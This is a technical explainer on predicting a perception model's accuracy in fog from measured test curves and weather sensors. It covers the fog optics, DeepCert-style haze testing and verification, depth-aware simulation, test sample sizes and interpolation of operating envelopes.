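# Predicting a vision model's accuracy in fog from test curves and weather sensors

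## The method and the argument behind it

A perception model is trained to identify what is in a scene, such as a pedestrian, from camera or other sensor data. Cars, drones and aircraft increasingly depend on these models, which make more mistakes in bad weather. To handle this, developers can measure a model's accuracy at many levels of fog, rain or glare during development and store the results as a curve. In operation, the system estimates the current weather from sensors, looks up the expected accuracy on the curve, and raises a flag if that accuracy is too low or the weather is outside the tested conditions.

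A curve is needed because a single published accuracy figure for a pedestrian detector may not hold in fog at dawn. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, trained such a detector on BDD100K, a large public set of photographs taken from cars, and split its results by weather and time of day. The detector found 65.3% of the people in the whole validation set (16,101 found, 8,549 missed) and 65.0% on clear days, but only 5 of 22 in foggy images taken at dawn or dusk.

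Twenty-two people is a very small sample, and a 95% confidence interval around that result runs from roughly 10% to 43%, but even the top of that range is far below 65%. The published figure does not reflect the poor result in fog because fog is so rare in the test set. The 22 people are fewer than one in a thousand of those in the set, so the overall share would still round to 0.653 even if the detector had missed all of them.

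Search-and-rescue drones have the same problem, but more severely. Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) point out in *AegisBench* that the two standard image collections for this task were taken in calm, clear daylight, while agencies launch the drones after floods, in wildfires and at night. On 300 real night photographs, detection software of this type found 2 of 759 people.

### Measuring a detector's accuracy

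A detector draws boxes around the things it reports and attaches a label and a score to each. The system keeps only boxes whose score exceeds a confidence threshold. Testers then compare the surviving boxes with boxes that people have drawn by hand, and count a match when the two overlap enough; a common rule asks that the shared area be at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. From these counts come the basic measures:

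- Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found: true positives / (true positives + false negatives).
- Precision is the share of reported objects that are real: true positives / (true positives + false positives).
- False positives per image is the average number of false reports in an image.

Many papers also report mean average precision (mAP), which combines precision and recall over all thresholds into one number between 0 and 1. It is useful for comparing models, but a deployed system runs at one threshold, and mAP does not show how many people the system will miss at that threshold.

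A detector's recall in fog depends a good deal on its threshold, so a recall figure means little without the threshold and the number of false positives it produces. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) tuned a detector's threshold, aiming to miss at most 20% of objects. With one threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25% in real fog photographs. Separate thresholds for each kind of weather reduced the misses to about 19%, but produced between 1.6 and 6.2 false positives per image. The same approach for night driving on BDD100K produced between 43 and 117 false positives per image, too many for a car to act on.

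Fog mostly reduces recall. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026), which concerns software for spotting drones, reports that recall fell much more sharply than precision as the fog thickened. Missed detections are harder to guard against than false ones, because a false detection at least produces a box that other parts of the system can check. If the detector misses a pedestrian, its output is the same as for an empty road. A system in service therefore cannot measure its own recall and has to infer it from something it can measure, in this case the weather.

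### What fog does to an image

By international convention, fog is a cloud of water droplets at ground level that reduces visibility to below one kilometre. The droplets harm a photograph in two ways. They scatter away some of the light travelling from a pedestrian to the lens, and they scatter light from the sun and sky into the lens, which lays a pale veil over the picture. Meteorologists call this veil airlight.

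A short formula covers both effects. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, use it to add fog to simulated driving scenes:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

Here J is the brightness an object would have in clear air, I is its brightness in the foggy picture, A is the brightness of the airlight, and d is the distance to the object in metres. The extinction coefficient β is the rate, per metre, at which fog removes light from a beam. Subtracting A from both sides leaves

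I − A = (J − A)·exp(−βd)

so whatever made the object stand out from the veil shrinks by the factor exp(−βd). For an object seen against the horizon this is Koschmieder's law, which dates from 1924: contrast falls as exp(−βd). The law has conditions. WMO's *Measurement of Visibility*, a chapter of the World Meteorological Organization's guide to instruments, requires uniform lighting along the whole path and scattering that does not depend on compass direction. A drifting fog bank can break the first of these, and so can a car's own headlights at night.

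Visibility, or meteorological optical range, is the distance over which air reduces a beam of light to 5% of its strength. Setting exp(−βV) = 0.05 and solving for the distance V gives

V = ln(20)/β ≈ 3/β

The choice of 5% relates the instrument's reading to what the eye sees, because at that distance a black object against the horizon sky keeps only 5% of its contrast. Weather stations also already record visibility; according to the Met Office's *How we measure visibility*, most British observing stations have sensors that report it. WMO cautions that the relation between beam loss and range holds for fog droplets but calls for more care in rain, snow and blowing sand.

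Panwar and colleagues chose three fog densities for their scenes. Koschmieder's law gives the share of contrast that survives in each:

| Fog | β (per metre) | Visibility | Left at 20 m | Left at 40 m | Left at 80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.018 | about 165 m | 70% | 49% | 24% |
| Moderate | 0.030 | about 100 m | 55% | 30% | 9% |
| Dense | 0.060 | about 50 m | 30% | 9% | 0.8% |

Suppose a pedestrian's coat differs from the veil by 100 steps on a camera's brightness scale of 0 to 255. At 40 metres in the dense fog, the difference falls to about 9 steps, ignoring any processing inside the camera. Distance and fog density are multiplied in the exponent, so a fog that hardly affects a person's visibility at 20 metres can hide them at 80.

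### From test to flag

Developers first choose a condition variable, the measurable quantity on the horizontal axis of the curve. The natural choice is visibility in metres for fog and rainfall in millimetres per hour for rain. They then run the finished model, with its threshold fixed, on images at many values of this variable and record the accuracy at each. This gives the performance profile, the model's measured accuracy as a function of one or more environmental conditions.

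Testing only in clear air and heavy fog would not be enough. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) tested a drone detector at graded levels of artificial fog and found that recall had already dropped from 0.919 in clear air to 0.382 in moderate fog. Because most of the loss came early, a straight line between the clear and heavy results would have put the failure at the wrong fog level.

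Testers often add fog artificially because real fog does not reliably occur at the densities they need. They measure its strength by a perturbation level ε, which runs from 0 to 1. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) give the example of a stop-sign detector that must reach an mAP of at least 0.90. On their fog curve, which is illustrative, mAP falls below 0.90 once ε exceeds 0.5. They argue that the detector meets the requirement if the fog in normal operation stays below that level. To apply this argument, someone must still work out how many metres of visibility correspond to an ε of 0.5.

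The operating envelope is the part of the profile where measured performance meets the requirement. In a made-up example, a detector must have a recall of at least 0.80. Its measured recall is 0.90 in clear air, 0.86 at 200 metres of visibility, 0.78 at 100 metres and 0.45 at 50 metres. A straight line between the middle two results crosses 0.80 at 125 metres, so the envelope runs from clear air down to 125 metres. The developers load the curve and this limit into the car.

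On the road, sensors supply a run-time estimate, which is the system's estimate of the condition variable while it operates, together with its uncertainty. Software looks up the curve and calculates the expected accuracy, which is the average accuracy predicted for the present conditions, given the profile and the run-time estimate. At an estimate of 300 metres, the curve gives a recall between 0.86 and 0.90, and the software does nothing. At 110 metres, the curve gives about 0.79, and the software raises the flag. At 30 metres, it also raises the flag, because the tests stopped at 50 metres and there is no curve to consult. Depending on the system, the car may then slow down, hand control to the driver or rely more on radar, which fog barely affects. In *DeepCert*, Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) also suggest that a haze sensor could guide the choice between models.

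A run-time monitor raises the flag by judging, during operation, whether the perception model can be relied on. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) describes a kind of monitor that aviation engineers already recognise, in which an independent sensing channel watches for conditions known in advance to push the model below an acceptable level. According to the paper, the monitor's value depends on engineers understanding those conditions well enough. Supporters of a rival design, model-centred assurance, object that the main system's perception will surely have better resources than the monitor's, so the monitor should use the same inputs. The objection has some force against a monitor that tries to interpret the scene for itself, but less against a visibility sensor, which only has to measure visibility. Someone still has to show that the sensor does this well.

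### Declared conditions and demonstrated conditions

Safety documents usually use the term operational design domain (ODD) rather than operating envelope. An ODD is the set of conditions in which the maker declares that a system is designed to operate, including types of road, range of speeds, time of day and weather. Standards bodies and regulators word their definitions differently, but nearly all refer to what the system is designed for.

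The ODD a maker declares can differ from the operating envelope found by testing. If the maker of the car in the example declares an ODD down to 100 metres of visibility, then at 110 metres the car is inside its ODD but outside its envelope, and a check against the ODD alone would pass it. The reverse mismatch is less dangerous. For example, a model may perform well at night although its maker has never declared it fit for night driving.

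A mismatch is likely because of when people write ODDs. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, note that experts usually write them early in development and that the result is often incomplete. Single limits can be fairly obvious, but interactions between conditions are much harder to specify beforehand, particularly where weather is involved. Christensen and colleagues propose deriving the ODD afterwards from recorded operating data. This makes the boundary less dependent on guesswork, but data on where a system has operated don't measure how accurate it was there, so such an ODD also needs a performance profile.

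Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, come closer to defining an operating envelope. They describe conditions by labels such as "clear" and by numbers such as rainfall and visibility, then look for the set of conditions in which the model's errors cause no more than an acceptable share of hazards. They add a margin for sampling error to that share and keep a run-time monitor for untrustworthy conditions that are wrongly included in the set.

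### The five premises

For the flag to go up when the model is unreliable, and to stay down the rest of the time, five things have to be true:

1. The weather that matters can be expressed in a few measurable quantities.
2. Accuracy depends on those quantities in a way that tests capture and service repeats.
3. Sensors estimate the quantities accurately and soon enough.
4. Average accuracy at the estimated condition is informative enough to act on.
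5. The system can tell when it has left the tested conditions.

If premise 1 is false, two scenes can give the same reading but very different accuracy. Vinaykumar and Kamasani found an example using artificial smoke and dust. At the highest severity, the two left almost the same overall contrast in the pictures (0.0475 and 0.0489 on their measure) and a similar amount of haze along the line of sight, but one detector's recall was 0.391 in the smoke and 0.058 in the dust. A curve that predicts recall from contrast can give only one value at that point, which would be badly wrong for at least one of the two. Developers could add another axis, such as the colour of the haze, but each axis multiplies the number of tests. Testing every combination of four variables at ten levels each takes ten thousand tests, compared with ten for one variable. Combinations do seem to matter. *On the Assessment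 of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) found that, of the weather settings it varied, fog density and the height of the sun had the largest effect, and that perception was most erratic when dense fog and a low sun occurred together.

Premise 2 can fail even when the curve exactly records the test results. Artificial fog may lack something that real fog has, or the pedestrians in the test photographs may be nearer and better lit than those on the road. The curve also applies only to the exact version of the model that was tested. In the stop-sign example, the vehicle's hardware needs a lighter software library that stores the model's internal numbers less precisely, so Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues would rerun the verification tests on that hardware.

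If premise 3 is false, the curve is still right, but the system reads it at the wrong visibility. If a sensor reports 200 metres when the true visibility is 80, the predicted recall for the example car would be 0.86, while the tests imply about 0.65. Delay has the same effect. A car at 108 kilometres an hour covers 30 metres a second, so a sensor reading averaged over ten seconds includes air up to 300 metres behind the car. The cheapest sensor is the camera already on board, but Taylor and colleagues report that their camera-only weather estimators did not isolate fog.

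Premise 4 concerns the use of an average. Even if the curve, the sensor and the lookup are all correct, an expected recall of 0.80 could mean that the detector misses each person in about one frame in five, or that it always finds four people in five and never finds the fifth. A camera captures many frames of the same pedestrian. If misses are independent, the chance of missing that pedestrian five frames in a row is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If the same person is missed in every frame, the chance is 1 in 5. The profile gives 0.80 in both cases, but the car ought to be driving only in the first. If most real misses are persistent, or if they fall mainly on distant people and children, a correct average would still be a poor guide to whether to brake.

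Premise 5 is partly easy to meet. If the sensor reports 30 metres of visibility and the tests stopped at 50, a single line of code can raise the flag. Conditions that have no axis on the curve, such as wildfire smoke, a low sun straight ahead or a film of mud on the lens, are harder to flag. If premise 5 is false, these would produce a normal reading, a high expected accuracy and no flag, so the method would fail without warning when a warning is most needed. For example, mud on the lens doesn't affect the air, so a visibility sensor elsewhere on the car would still report two kilometres. A US investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance software concerns the same general problem of whether a system can detect that its own cameras are no longer good enough.

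## Measuring accuracy as fog increases

DeepCert (Paterson et al., 2021) is a good example of how testers build a performance profile, because every step is simple and the code is public. It tests image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture, so accuracy is the share of pictures labeled correctly. Most of the procedure also works for a pedestrian detector, but measuring a detector's accuracy requires matching boxes and setting a confidence threshold.

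### Adding haze to an image

DeepCert adds haze by changing the colour of every pixel:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

Here x is the pixel's original colour, C is the colour of the haze, ε is the perturbation level and x′ is the resulting colour. Each colour is three numbers between 0 and 1, for red, green and blue. At ε = 0 the picture is unchanged, and at ε = 1 every pixel has the colour C.

Between ε = 0 and ε = 1, haze shrinks the differences between pixels. For example, a speed-limit sign might have dark digits of brightness 0.1 on a pale background of 0.9. In white haze (C = 1) at ε = 0.5, the digits rise to 0.55 and the background to 0.95, so the gap between them halves from 0.8 to 0.4. At ε = 0.9, the gap is only 0.08.

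This is the fog formula with 1 − ε in place of t, but DeepCert uses one ε for the whole picture, which treats everything in it as equally far away. That is reasonable for a close-cropped photograph of a road sign, but not for a street with one pedestrian at 20 metres and another at 80.

DeepCert can also change contrast and blur. Its contrast setting pushes dark areas towards black and bright areas towards white, as happens when a camera with a fixed aperture faces a very bright scene. At ε = 0.5, everything darker than 0.25 turns black and everything brighter than 0.75 turns white. Its blur setting replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and ε sets how far the averaging spreads. Equal ε values don't mean equal severity across disturbances, so testers can use ε to compare two models under the same disturbance but not to compare haze with blur.

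### Finding the level at which each image fails

For each image, DeepCert searches for the level of haze at which the model starts to give the wrong label. It does this by binary search, which halves the range of possible answers at every step. Suppose the image is a photograph of a 70 km/h sign:

1. The model labels the clear picture correctly, so the failure level is somewhere between 0 and 1.
2. DeepCert adds haze at 0.5. The model is still right, so the range shrinks to 0.5–1.
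3. At 0.75 the model is wrong, so the range shrinks to 0.5–0.75.
4. At 0.625 the model is right, so the range shrinks to 0.625–0.75.

The search stops when the range is narrower than 0.002, which takes nine halvings. Including the check on the clear picture, the model runs ten times per image. Trying every level in steps of 0.002 would take 501 runs. If the model gets the clear picture wrong, DeepCert records a failure level of 0 and skips the search.

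The accuracy at any ε is the share of images whose failure level is higher than ε. For example, if ten images have failure levels of 0, 0.21, 0.38, 0.45, 0.52, 0.58, 0.63, 0.70, 0.77 and 0.85, the accuracy is 0.9 on clear images (ε = 0), 0.6 at ε = 0.5 and 0.2 at ε = 0.75. With thousands of images, the steps are small enough that the curve looks smooth.

DeepCert also saves each picture at the fog level where the model failed on it. An engineer can judge from the picture whether a person could still have read the sign, which is much harder to tell from a number like 0.63.

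An accuracy curve built from the fog level at which each image first fails can never rise, because a failed image counts as wrong at every higher level. The method therefore assumes that more fog never helps the model with a given image, which is usually but not always true.

### The traffic-sign study

Paterson and colleagues tested the method on seven speed-limit signs, from 30 to 120 km/h, from a public collection of German traffic-sign photographs. The test set had 4,110 images, each 32 pixels square. They trained two models of each of three kinds. On clear images, the small simple networks (1A and 1B) scored 0.816 and 0.847, and the larger simple networks (2A and 2B) scored 0.868 and 0.866. The convolutional networks (3A and 3B), which scan a picture with small filters and suit images better, scored 0.988 and 0.984.

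On these scores, 3A is the best model. In haze it stays ahead of 3B until ε reaches about 0.7, after which 3B is more accurate. Its lead on clear images was also small, at 0.004 or about 16 signs out of 4,110, and could well be chance.

A crossing at 0.7 may not matter much in practice, because by then the haze has removed 70% of the contrast and both models may already be below the required accuracy. The larger simple networks are a clearer warning against choosing a model by its clear-image score. Model 2A had the best such score of the four simple networks, but it got worse so quickly that others beat it after only a little haze.

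Which of two models is more accurate on average can depend on how often there is haze. Suppose model P has an accuracy of 0.95 in clear air and 0.60 in haze, and model Q has 0.93 and 0.80. If 5% of driving is in haze, P is more accurate on average (0.933 against 0.924). If 20% is in haze, Q is more accurate (0.904 against 0.880). The two are equal at about 9%. Choosing by clear-weather accuracy alone would mean picking P even for a car in a town where haze is common. If a safety requirement has to hold in haze as well as on average, Q would be the better choice even where haze is rare.

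The ranking of the models also changes with the disturbance. When Paterson and colleagues varied the contrast, model 3B did better than 3A, and 2B did badly, though it had done fairly well in haze. They also tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. The convolutional networks did far better than the simple networks on this set under most conditions, but worse in blur above ε = 0.7.

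An overall accuracy curve can hide large differences between classes. Model 3B tolerated more haze than 3A on the 30 km/h sign but less on the 70 km/h sign. It also misread some 70 km/h signs in light haze that 3A read correctly. An engineer who wanted to use 3B could look for something those images have in common and collect more training images like them.

Haze hardly seemed to reduce accuracy on the 50 km/h sign, but only because both convolutional networks label a completely blank picture "50 km/h". That sign appears in 750 of the 4,110 test images, so a model that labels every image "50 km/h" still scores 18%. The bottom of the overall curve is therefore no evidence that the model can read any signs in thick haze. This default label would also be dangerous on the road, because a car that read every hidden sign as 50 would drive too fast past 30 km/h signs.

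### An image that fails, recovers and fails again

Testing checks a model only at chosen levels of haze, so a model that is right at 0.3 and 0.4 may still be wrong at 0.35. Formal verification instead proves a statement about every level in a range.

Paterson and colleagues did this with Marabou, a program that treats a neural network as a set of equations and inequalities. For one image, they used Marabou to search for an ε between 0 and some limit p at which a wrong label scores at least as high as the right one. If no such value exists, the model is right at every level up to p. The approach works well for haze because each pixel of a fixed picture changes linearly with ε. The networks are also piecewise linear, and Marabou can solve problems of this kind exactly.

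They ran Marabou on 30 traffic-sign images for each of the two smallest networks, and it found the same failure levels as testing did. On CIFAR-10 they again used 30 images and two small networks, and this time one picture of a truck gave a different answer with model 4A:

| Haze level ε | Label from model 4A |
|---|---|
| 0.002 to 0.050 | truck (correct) |
| 0.0723 to 0.15 | automobile |
| 0.18 and 0.20 | truck (correct) |
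| 0.365 | bird |

Testing had found only the failure at 0.365 because the binary search begins at 0.5, where the model is wrong, and moves down to 0.25, where the model is right. It then searches only between 0.25 and 0.5, so it never reaches the earlier failure. That failure starts in haze that a driver might not notice, with 93% of the contrast remaining.

Accuracy on a single image therefore doesn't have to fall steadily as fog increases, even if the average over many images does. DeepCert's testing curve counts the truck as correct up to 0.365, so it slightly overstates accuracy in light haze. The overstatement may be small, since only one of the images checked behaved this way, but 30 images per model is too few to be sure.

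A simple remedy is to run the model on every image at every level of a fixed grid and count the right and wrong answers at each level. With 21 levels (0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on), this takes about twice as many runs as the binary search. It would have caught the truck at 0.10 and 0.15. It also measures the share of images that the model gets right at the current level of haze, which is what the system in service needs. Formal verification measures something stricter, the share that the model gets right at that level and every lower one.

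The smallest haze level that causes an error also differs from an older measure of robustness, the smallest change to individual pixels that causes an error. For one traffic sign, the smallest pixel change was 0.002 for both models 1A and 1B, but 1A withstood twice as much haze (0.451 against 0.225). For another sign, 1B was three times as robust by the pixel measure, but 1A withstood more haze, so the pixel measure can't replace testing with fog.

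### Formal verification since 2021

These were small models even for 2021. Model 4A, which confused the truck with a car, labelled only 49% of clear CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Formal verification was slow even at that size, so the documentation for Contextual Robustness, the software released with DeepCert, recommends running it on only some of the images.

The tools have improved a lot since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) compared thirteen of them. The winner, α,β-CROWN, supports convolutional networks and transformers, the two designs behind most current vision models. It uses bound propagation, which takes a range of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain the network's output. If that range is too wide to prove anything, the tool splits the inputs into smaller ranges and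 tries again. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, applied bound propagation to four small networks that steer a simulated car from camera pictures. At each position on the road they rendered the same view twice, once in clear air and once in fog, at night or under a low sun. They then blended the two pictures:

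x(s) = x_clear + s·(x_condition − x_clear)

If a plain colour replaces the second picture, this is the same as DeepCert's haze formula. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a standard fog formula instead of rendered pictures, but dropped it because it affected the networks far more than the simulator's own fog did.

The only unknown in the blend is the strength, s, so the calculation can cover every strength from 0 to 1 at once. It showed that one of the networks passed on the clear and full-strength pictures but had its worst steering error at a strength in between, so checking only those two pictures is not enough.

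Their calculation for an urban road covered 133 positions and took minutes on one graphics processor. They compare this with the 10¹³³ possible combinations of ten strengths at each position. This comparison overstates the savings, because the calculation treats each picture separately, and testing ten strengths at each position would take only 1,330 runs. The calculation's real advantage is that it also covers the strengths those runs would skip.

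The networks had between about 5,000 and 102,000 artificial neurons, because larger networks take more computation to verify. The method also needs the trained weights, which a supplier may not want to share. For a full-sized pedestrian detector, most of the profile will still come from testing, and verification is more useful for checking selected images between the tested fog levels.

### Detectors, and fog that thickens with distance

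Testing a pedestrian detector in fog requires haze that gets thicker with distance. The haze function in Kitware's open-source Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) can produce this from a strength factor, a sky colour and a depth map, which gives each pixel's relative distance on a scale from 0 to 1. The sample depth map in NRTK's *Demonstrating Fog/Haze Perturbations* runs from 1.0 at the top of the picture to 0.2 at the bottom. With a factor of 1.5 and the usual exponential formula, exp(−factor × depth), an object at the horizon keeps 22% of its contrast and one at the bottom of the picture keeps 74%.

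In *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, RichardWebster and Veenhuis used the toolkit to build a profile for YOLO11n, a small general-purpose detector. They added haze to one drone photograph at 30 levels, with factors from 0 to 2.7. In the clear photograph, the detector reported 23 objects: 15 cars, five people, two trucks and a motorcycle. They used mAP to score how well the detections in each hazy version matched those 23.

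The score fell almost in a straight line and reached zero at a factor of about 2.5. Small objects (under 32 by 32 pixels) disappeared much sooner than medium-sized ones, many of them by a factor of about 1.0. A pedestrian far ahead of a car is a small object in the image, so a single curve for all sizes would overestimate accuracy on the people the car most needs to detect early.

The exercise is a demonstration, and its numbers are of little use for predicting how a real system would perform. The detector is scored against its own output in clear air, so it would start from a perfect 1.0 even if it had missed ten people in the clear photograph. Testers who need recall have to compare the detections with boxes drawn by hand. The exercise also used only one photograph, so the curve for motorcycles, which drops to zero at a factor of about 0.5, describes a single motorcycle.

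The sweep doesn't use the depth map either. RichardWebster and Veenhuis credit the depth map for nearby objects staying detectable longer, but their code leaves it out, and NRTK's *Haze Simulation Module* defaults to a uniform depth. The published curve is therefore for uniform haze, like DeepCert's, and the nearby cars probably stayed detectable longer because they are larger in the image. Anyone who builds a profile this way should check which depth map the sweep used, since two curves with the same horizontal-axis label could describe different fog.

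RichardWebster and Veenhuis also simulated rain on the lens, with up to 275 droplets in 15 steps. The resulting curve was much rougher, because the position of the droplets mattered as much as their number. A droplet over a distant pedestrian does more harm than ten over the sky, so each level needs several random arrangements, and the profile should show how much the results vary as well as their average.

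Kitware is still comparing its artificial images with real ones, and in NRTK's *Validation and Trust* it advises against using the toolkit for certification.

### How many tests each level needs

If a model's true error rate at one level of fog were 1%, the chance of it making no errors on n test images would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. About 300 tests without an error are therefore enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate at that level is below 1%. With one error, the number of tests needed rises to 473, and with two errors to 628. Showing an error rate below 0.1% would take almost 3,000 tests without an error.

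The tests have to be independent. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second gives 300 pictures, but if they all show the same pedestrian, they are closer to one test than to 300. The same is true of 300 copies of one photograph, each with a slightly different amount of haze.

Collecting 300 images for one level of fog is manageable, but the number needed multiplies when several conditions matter at once. Testing fog, rain, the height of the sun, glare and dirt on the lens at five levels each would require covering 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations, or cells. With 299 failure-free tests in each cell, testers would need about 934,000 independent images. Many combinations, such as heavy rain in thick fog with a low sun, are so rare that there may be no real photographs of them.

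### Predicting combinations from pairs

Fewer tests are needed if we measure the model's accuracy under single disturbances and pairs, then predict its accuracy under other combinations. Suppose the model is right on 90% of images with some blur, 80% with a change of contrast and 70% with a change of scale. If the three disturbances affect accuracy independently, which is often not the case, it should be right on about 50% of images with all three (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7).

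In *TestifAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) replaced the multiplication with a small prediction model. They gave each disturbance six levels, including "none", so three disturbances make 216 combinations. They tested the vision model on the 91 combinations with no more than two disturbances present, then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the share of correct answers in the other 125. Four disturbances make 1,296 combinations, of which only 171 need testing.

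They tried this on five tasks, including traffic signs and object detection in driving photographs. To check the predictions, they ran every combination in full. The method cut the number of model runs by 58% to 83%, partly because it stopped testing a combination once its score had settled. The average error over whole groups of combinations was below 7%, and more than 90% of individual predictions were within 0.1 of the true value.

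The second figure overstates the method's accuracy because the 216 combinations include the 91 that Arif and colleagues had measured and used for training, and the predictions for these were very close. If all the larger errors fell among the other 125, as many as one in six of the predictions for those combinations could have been wrong by more than 0.1. When all three disturbances were at level 3 or higher, the random forest had not been trained on any of the combinations, and its error for the group as a whole was 0.109 at worst.

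An error of 0.1 is large when the required recall is 0.80. If the predicted recall is 0.85, the true recall could be 0.75, and the system would treat a failing condition as safe. The predictions were also less reliable for traffic signs than for driving photographs, and the disturbances did not include fog. Arif and colleagues suggest adding a few tests that combine three disturbances where engineers suspect effects that tests of pairs don't show.

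For the five weather conditions above, testing only single conditions and pairs would reduce the 3,125 cells to 181, provided that one of the five levels is "none". At 299 images per cell, that is still about 54,000 images, but a large developer could manage it. The method would then have to predict accuracy under all five conditions at once from tests of at most two, and Arif and colleagues only went as far as four. Their method seems most useful for finding which combinations to test. A combination shouldn't count as part of the operating envelope until somebody has measured the model's accuracy on it.

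The order in which software applies the disturbances also matters. Blurring a picture and then adding haze can give a different result from adding the haze first, and in the real world both happen at once. If testers treat each order as a separate case, the 216 combinations become 916.

### Between the tested levels

A profile has measurements at a limited number of levels, but a car's sensor can report any visibility. Software fills the gaps by interpolation, usually with a straight line between neighbouring measurements. For the made-up detector with a required recall of 0.80, the line between a recall of 0.86 at 200 metres and 0.78 at 100 metres gives a limit of 125 metres.

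The line is only a guess at recall between the tested visibilities. If recall drops quickly below 200 metres and then levels off, it might already be 0.79 at 150 metres, where the line gives 0.82. A more careful rule is to use the measurement from the next thicker fog tested. Between 200 and 100 metres the software would use 0.78, and the envelope would end at 200 metres. This rule is safe as long as recall never improves as fog gets thicker, but it excludes a lot of driving unless the tested levels are close together.

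Neither rule is safe if recall can dip and recover between two levels. The truck picture shows that this can happen with a single image. A curve that averages thousands of images is much smoother, because different images fail at different levels, but a dip that many images share would remain. Testers can check for such a dip with little effort by testing an extra level in the middle of each gap and comparing the result with the line.

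Each measurement also has sampling error. If a detector finds a share p of n pedestrians, a 95% confidence interval for the true share is roughly

p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n)

Drawing this interval at every level and joining the ends gives a confidence band around the curve. A cautious developer would set the limit of the envelope where the lower edge of the band, rather than the curve itself, meets the requirement. For the made-up detector, the limit then depends on the number of pedestrians tested at each level:

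| Pedestrians per level | Lower edge at 200 m | Lower edge at 100 m | Envelope ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.826 | 0.739 | 170 m |
| 2,500 | 0.846 | 0.764 | 144 m |
| 10,000 | 0.853 | 0.772 | 135 m |

More testing can therefore extend the conditions in which the car may drive without any change to the detector. The extra images are best collected in fog where recall is close to the requirement. At 50 metres, where this detector's recall is 0.45, a few hundred pedestrians are enough to show that it fails.

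The band is also less than 95% likely to contain the whole true curve, because each interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value only at its own fog level. If the errors at ten levels were independent, all ten intervals would contain their true values only about 60% of the time. To be 95% sure of the whole curve, testers can replace 1.96 with 2.81, which makes the band about 43% wider.

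Testers tend to add different amounts of fog to the same photographs, so the errors at different fog levels are usually not independent. Using the same pedestrians each time makes the levels easier to compare. But if the photographs happen to show too many people close to the camera, measured recall will be too high at every level. Correcting this requires new photographs, because adding more levels of fog to the same ones leaves the error in place.

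## Matching test conditions to real weather

A visibility sensor gives visibility in metres, but a profile measured in uniform haze is plotted against the perturbation level ε. Engineers have to convert between the two before a car can use the profile. The conversion depends on the distance to each object, and a single photograph usually contains objects at many distances.

### Converting visibility to ε

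Uniform haze leaves a share 1 − ε of an object's contrast. Real fog leaves exp(−βd) at distance d, with β ≈ 3/V. Setting the two shares equal gives

ε = 1 − exp(−βd) ≈ 1 − exp(−3d/V)

When visibility is 100 metres, β is 0.03 per metre. The same picture can contain objects 10 and 50 metres away. Light from the nearer object keeps exp(−0.3), or 74%, of its strength, so ε is 0.26. Light from the farther one keeps exp(−1.5), or 22%, so ε is 0.78.

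| Visibility | ε at 10 m | ε at 25 m | ε at 50 m | ε at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| 200 m | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| 100 m | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| 50 m | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The same values recur along the diagonals because only the ratio of distance to visibility matters.

The formula can also convert a limit on ε into a minimum visibility, once engineers specify the distance from which the car must recognise the object. At ε = 0.5, visibility is about 4.3 times that distance. The stop-sign detector that stays accurate up to ε = 0.5 therefore needs about 43 metres of visibility to read a sign from 10 metres away, 130 metres to read it from 30 metres, and 260 metres to read it from 60 metres.

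Uniform haze doesn't match any real fog on a street with objects at many distances. A haze of 0.5 corresponds to a visibility of 43 metres for a pedestrian 10 metres away, but 217 metres for one 50 metres away. Whatever visibility the tester assigns to the image, the haze will be too thick on near objects or too thin on far ones.

For some disturbances, there is no conversion between test severity and a field measurement. In Vinaykumar and Kamasani's smoke, dust and darkness tests, severity rises with a physical quantity, but they did not fit the levels to measurements from real disasters. Their curves can show which detector loses accuracy faster, but a drone could not use them to predict its detector's accuracy from a smoke measurement.

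### Adding fog by distance

In depth-aware simulation, the haze thickens with distance, so the tester can set one visibility for the whole image and plot the profile directly against visibility in metres. This fixes the mismatch between test conditions and real weather as long as the distances are accurate.

Panwar and colleagues took exact distances from their driving simulator, but distances in photographs of real streets have to be estimated. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, used a neural network that estimates distance from a single picture, with an average error of about 15% on a standard set of road scenes. In the fog formula, a 15% error in distance has the same effect as a 15% error in β. If the network places a pedestrian 15% too far away in a picture labelled 100 metres visibility, the pedestrian gets the fog of 87 metres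 visibility.

Mohamed and Huang also tried a method that fills the gaps between distances measured by lidar, which uses laser pulses. Its average error was only about 5%, but it placed parts of the sky 40 to 50 metres away. At a visibility of 100 metres, that sky would keep 22% to 30% of its original appearance, whereas real fog would hide it completely. They therefore chose the less accurate network. For a pedestrian profile, it might be better to use lidar for the road and a fixed large distance for the sky.

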